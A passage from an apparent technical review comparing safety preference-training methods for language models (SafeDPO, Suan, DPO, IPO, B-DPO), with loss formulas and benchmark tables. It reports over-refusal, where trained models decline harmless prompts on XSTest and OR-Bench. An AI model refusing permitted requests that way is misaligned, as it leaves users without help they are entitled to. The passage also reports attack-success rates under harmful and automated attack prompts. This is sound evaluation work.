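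The lost probability has to go to other answers. In the four-answer example, it can only go to answers in the pairs, so the safe and unsafe answers can't all become less likely at once. A language model can give many answers that aren't in the pairs, and the loss doesn't constrain these, so the probability may go to unsafe or even incoherent ones.

A larger margin leaves more room for displacement because training widens the gap for longer. BFPO's targets limit the gap, but its loss also depends only on m, so the likelihoods of both answers can still fall together as the gap approaches its target.

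### Suan's loss

Cherednichenko and Klypa designed Suan to limit this drift, with a loss that has two parts:

L = −log σ(log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x) + τ) + β · Σ log cosh(½ log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))),

where the sum runs over the two answers y_w and y_l. They use τ = 1 and β = 0.1. (This τ has nothing to do with BFPO's.)

The first part raises the probability of the safe answer relative to the other answer. It compares the answers' actual probabilities rather than their changes from the reference model, so a pair that the model already gets right has little influence. The constant τ works in the opposite direction from SafeDPO's margin, lowering the weight on a pair of equally likely answers from 0.50 to 0.27.

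The second part pulls each answer's probability back towards its value under the reference model. If the safe answer's probability falls below that value, this part pushes it back up, whatever happens to the unsafe answer. The pull on an answer cannot exceed β/2, or 0.05. The push from the first part falls to that level once the safe answer is about seven times as likely as the unsafe one. With its usual margin, SafeDPO's push fades only at a much higher ratio.

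The loss has no term for safety labels. Cherednichenko and Klypa use the labels beforehand to form pairs in which a safe answer is preferred to an unsafe one.

### Tests on eight open models

Cherednichenko and Klypa compared Suan with DPO, IPO and SafeDPO on eight open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. They fine-tuned each model on general instructions, then trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K.

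The table averages the published results over the eight models. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, averaged over four collections. OR-Bench, like XSTest, contains harmless prompts that sound harmful. A language model scored answer quality from 1 to 5 on three sets of general requests.

| Method | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Answer quality |
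|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.05 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.69 |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 3.98 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.70 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.16 |

SafeDPO had the lowest attack success but also by far the lowest answer quality. Some of its safety probably comes from damage to the models, since a model that writes nonsense doesn't give usable instructions for a crime. The damage was worst in Gemma-2, whose AlpacaEval quality score fell from 4.37 to 2.13 and whose accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 64% to 33%.

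Damage to the models doesn't explain the refusals, though, because Falcon-3 and Qwen-3 trained with SafeDPO still scored about 4 on AlpacaEval, yet both refused about 16% of XSTest's harmless prompts. When asked in an OR-Bench prompt how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes, Mistral trained with SafeDPO replied that this isn't possible, while the Suan version listed steps.

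Plain DPO refused more harmless prompts than SafeDPO on seven of the eight models, on both benchmarks. DPO has no margin, so over-refusal can occur without one. The choice of training pairs may explain DPO's result, since it seems to have learned only from pairs where a safe answer was preferred to an unsafe one, while SafeDPO also learned from pairs of safe answers where the more helpful one was preferred.

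Suan seems to have used the same pairs as DPO, yet its over-refusal rate on XSTest was 7.4%, compared with 25.3% for DPO. If so, the difference must come from the loss. Suan and IPO both stop widening the gap between the two answers early, and both refused few harmless prompts. Together with the XSTest results for DPO-Harmless, this suggests that over-refusal depends heavily on how hard and how long training pushes the answers apart.

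Suan over-refused less than SafeDPO, but its attack success was about three times as high. Cherednichenko and Klypa describe Suan's safety as state of the art, but their results show a trade-off between over-refusal and attack success.

They tracked the likelihood of preferred answers in Gemma-2 and found that it fell markedly under DPO and SafeDPO, while Suan largely avoided the decline. SafeDPO also damaged Gemma-2 more than the other models, which fits the idea that the decline harms answer quality. But evidence from one model isn't enough to establish the link, and an overly aggressive training run could cause both problems.

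The learning rate gives some reason to suspect such a run. Cherednichenko and Klypa used a peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for every method, 200 times the rate that Kim and colleagues used for SafeDPO. They trained LoRA adapters on models with compressed weights, and adapters usually tolerate higher rates, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a rate that suits Suan may be too high for SafeDPO's more persistent push.

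Suan also had the advantage of tuning, while SafeDPO ran with its published defaults. Cherednichenko and Klypa chose Suan's τ and β on Llama 3.1, and picked τ using three of the benchmarks in the main results. They also varied β for DPO and SafeDPO on Llama 3.1, but report that it didn't predictably control how far either method drifted from the reference model. A similar search over SafeDPO's learning rate and margin would show whether the loss of quality is avoidable.

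### SafeDPO in the B-DPO experiments

Zhao and colleagues used much lower learning rates, between 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, and SafeDPO did far less damage. They trained three 7-billion-parameter chat models for one pass over 20,000 PKU pairs. After SafeDPO training, each model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was within one percentage point of the original model's. The largest fall on any of their four general benchmarks was about 6 points, for Mistral on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

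This makes it unlikely that SafeDPO always ruins a model, but these benchmarks measure the quality of ordinary chat answers less directly than the tests in the Suan paper.

The safety gains were also smaller. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that received a safe answer, as judged by Qwen3-14B. StrongReject is a collection of harmful requests, and the XSTest figures cover only its 200 harmful prompts.

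| Model | Test | Before training | DPO | SafeDPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | StrongReject | 80.5% | 84.0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | XSTest | 82.5% | 81.5% | 80.5% | 84.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StrongReject | 47.1% | 70.3% | 72.2% | 73.5% |
| Mistral-7B | XSTest | 75.0% | 79.0% | 81.5% | 82.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | StrongReject | 67.5% | 78.9% | 80.5% | 85.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | XSTest | 80.5% | 82.0% | 85.5% | 87.5% |

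These models gave between 29 and 39 unsafe answers on the same 200 XSTest prompts where Kim and colleagues counted none from SafeDPO. The results don't contradict each other, because the models, the judge and the length of training all differ. But a developer can't assume that SafeDPO will make 100% of answers safe on another model. Its resistance to automated attacks was uneven, and under one kind of attack two of the three models were less safe after training than before.

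SafeDPO beat plain DPO by only about 2 points on StrongReject, probably because Zhao and colleagues had already ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one in the pairs for harmful prompts. SafeDPO's sorting had little to change, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of the margin, whose size the paper doesn't give.

Zhao and colleagues' own method, B-DPO, estimates how strongly the model associates each answer in a pair with the prompt, then gives less weight to the answer with the stronger association. This is meant to stop the model from memorising one side of the pair. If the model links the safe answer more strongly to the prompt, B-DPO pushes the unsafe answer down harder than it pushes the safe one up. That could increase likelihood displacement, which they didn't measure.

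B-DPO scored highest in every row of the table, but its results need the same caution as Suan's, because both teams were promoting a rival to SafeDPO and chose SafeDPO's settings themselves, as Nguyen and colleagues did with BSO. Zhao and colleagues also selected B-DPO's main setting by its StrongReject score on Qwen2, and its lead over SafeDPO was largest on that same test.

Half of the prompts in their training set were harmless, a much better balance than in most work with PKU data. If a shortage of harmless prompts causes over-refusal, SafeDPO should refuse less often after this training. They left out XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, so running those on the three SafeDPO models would be an easy way to test this.
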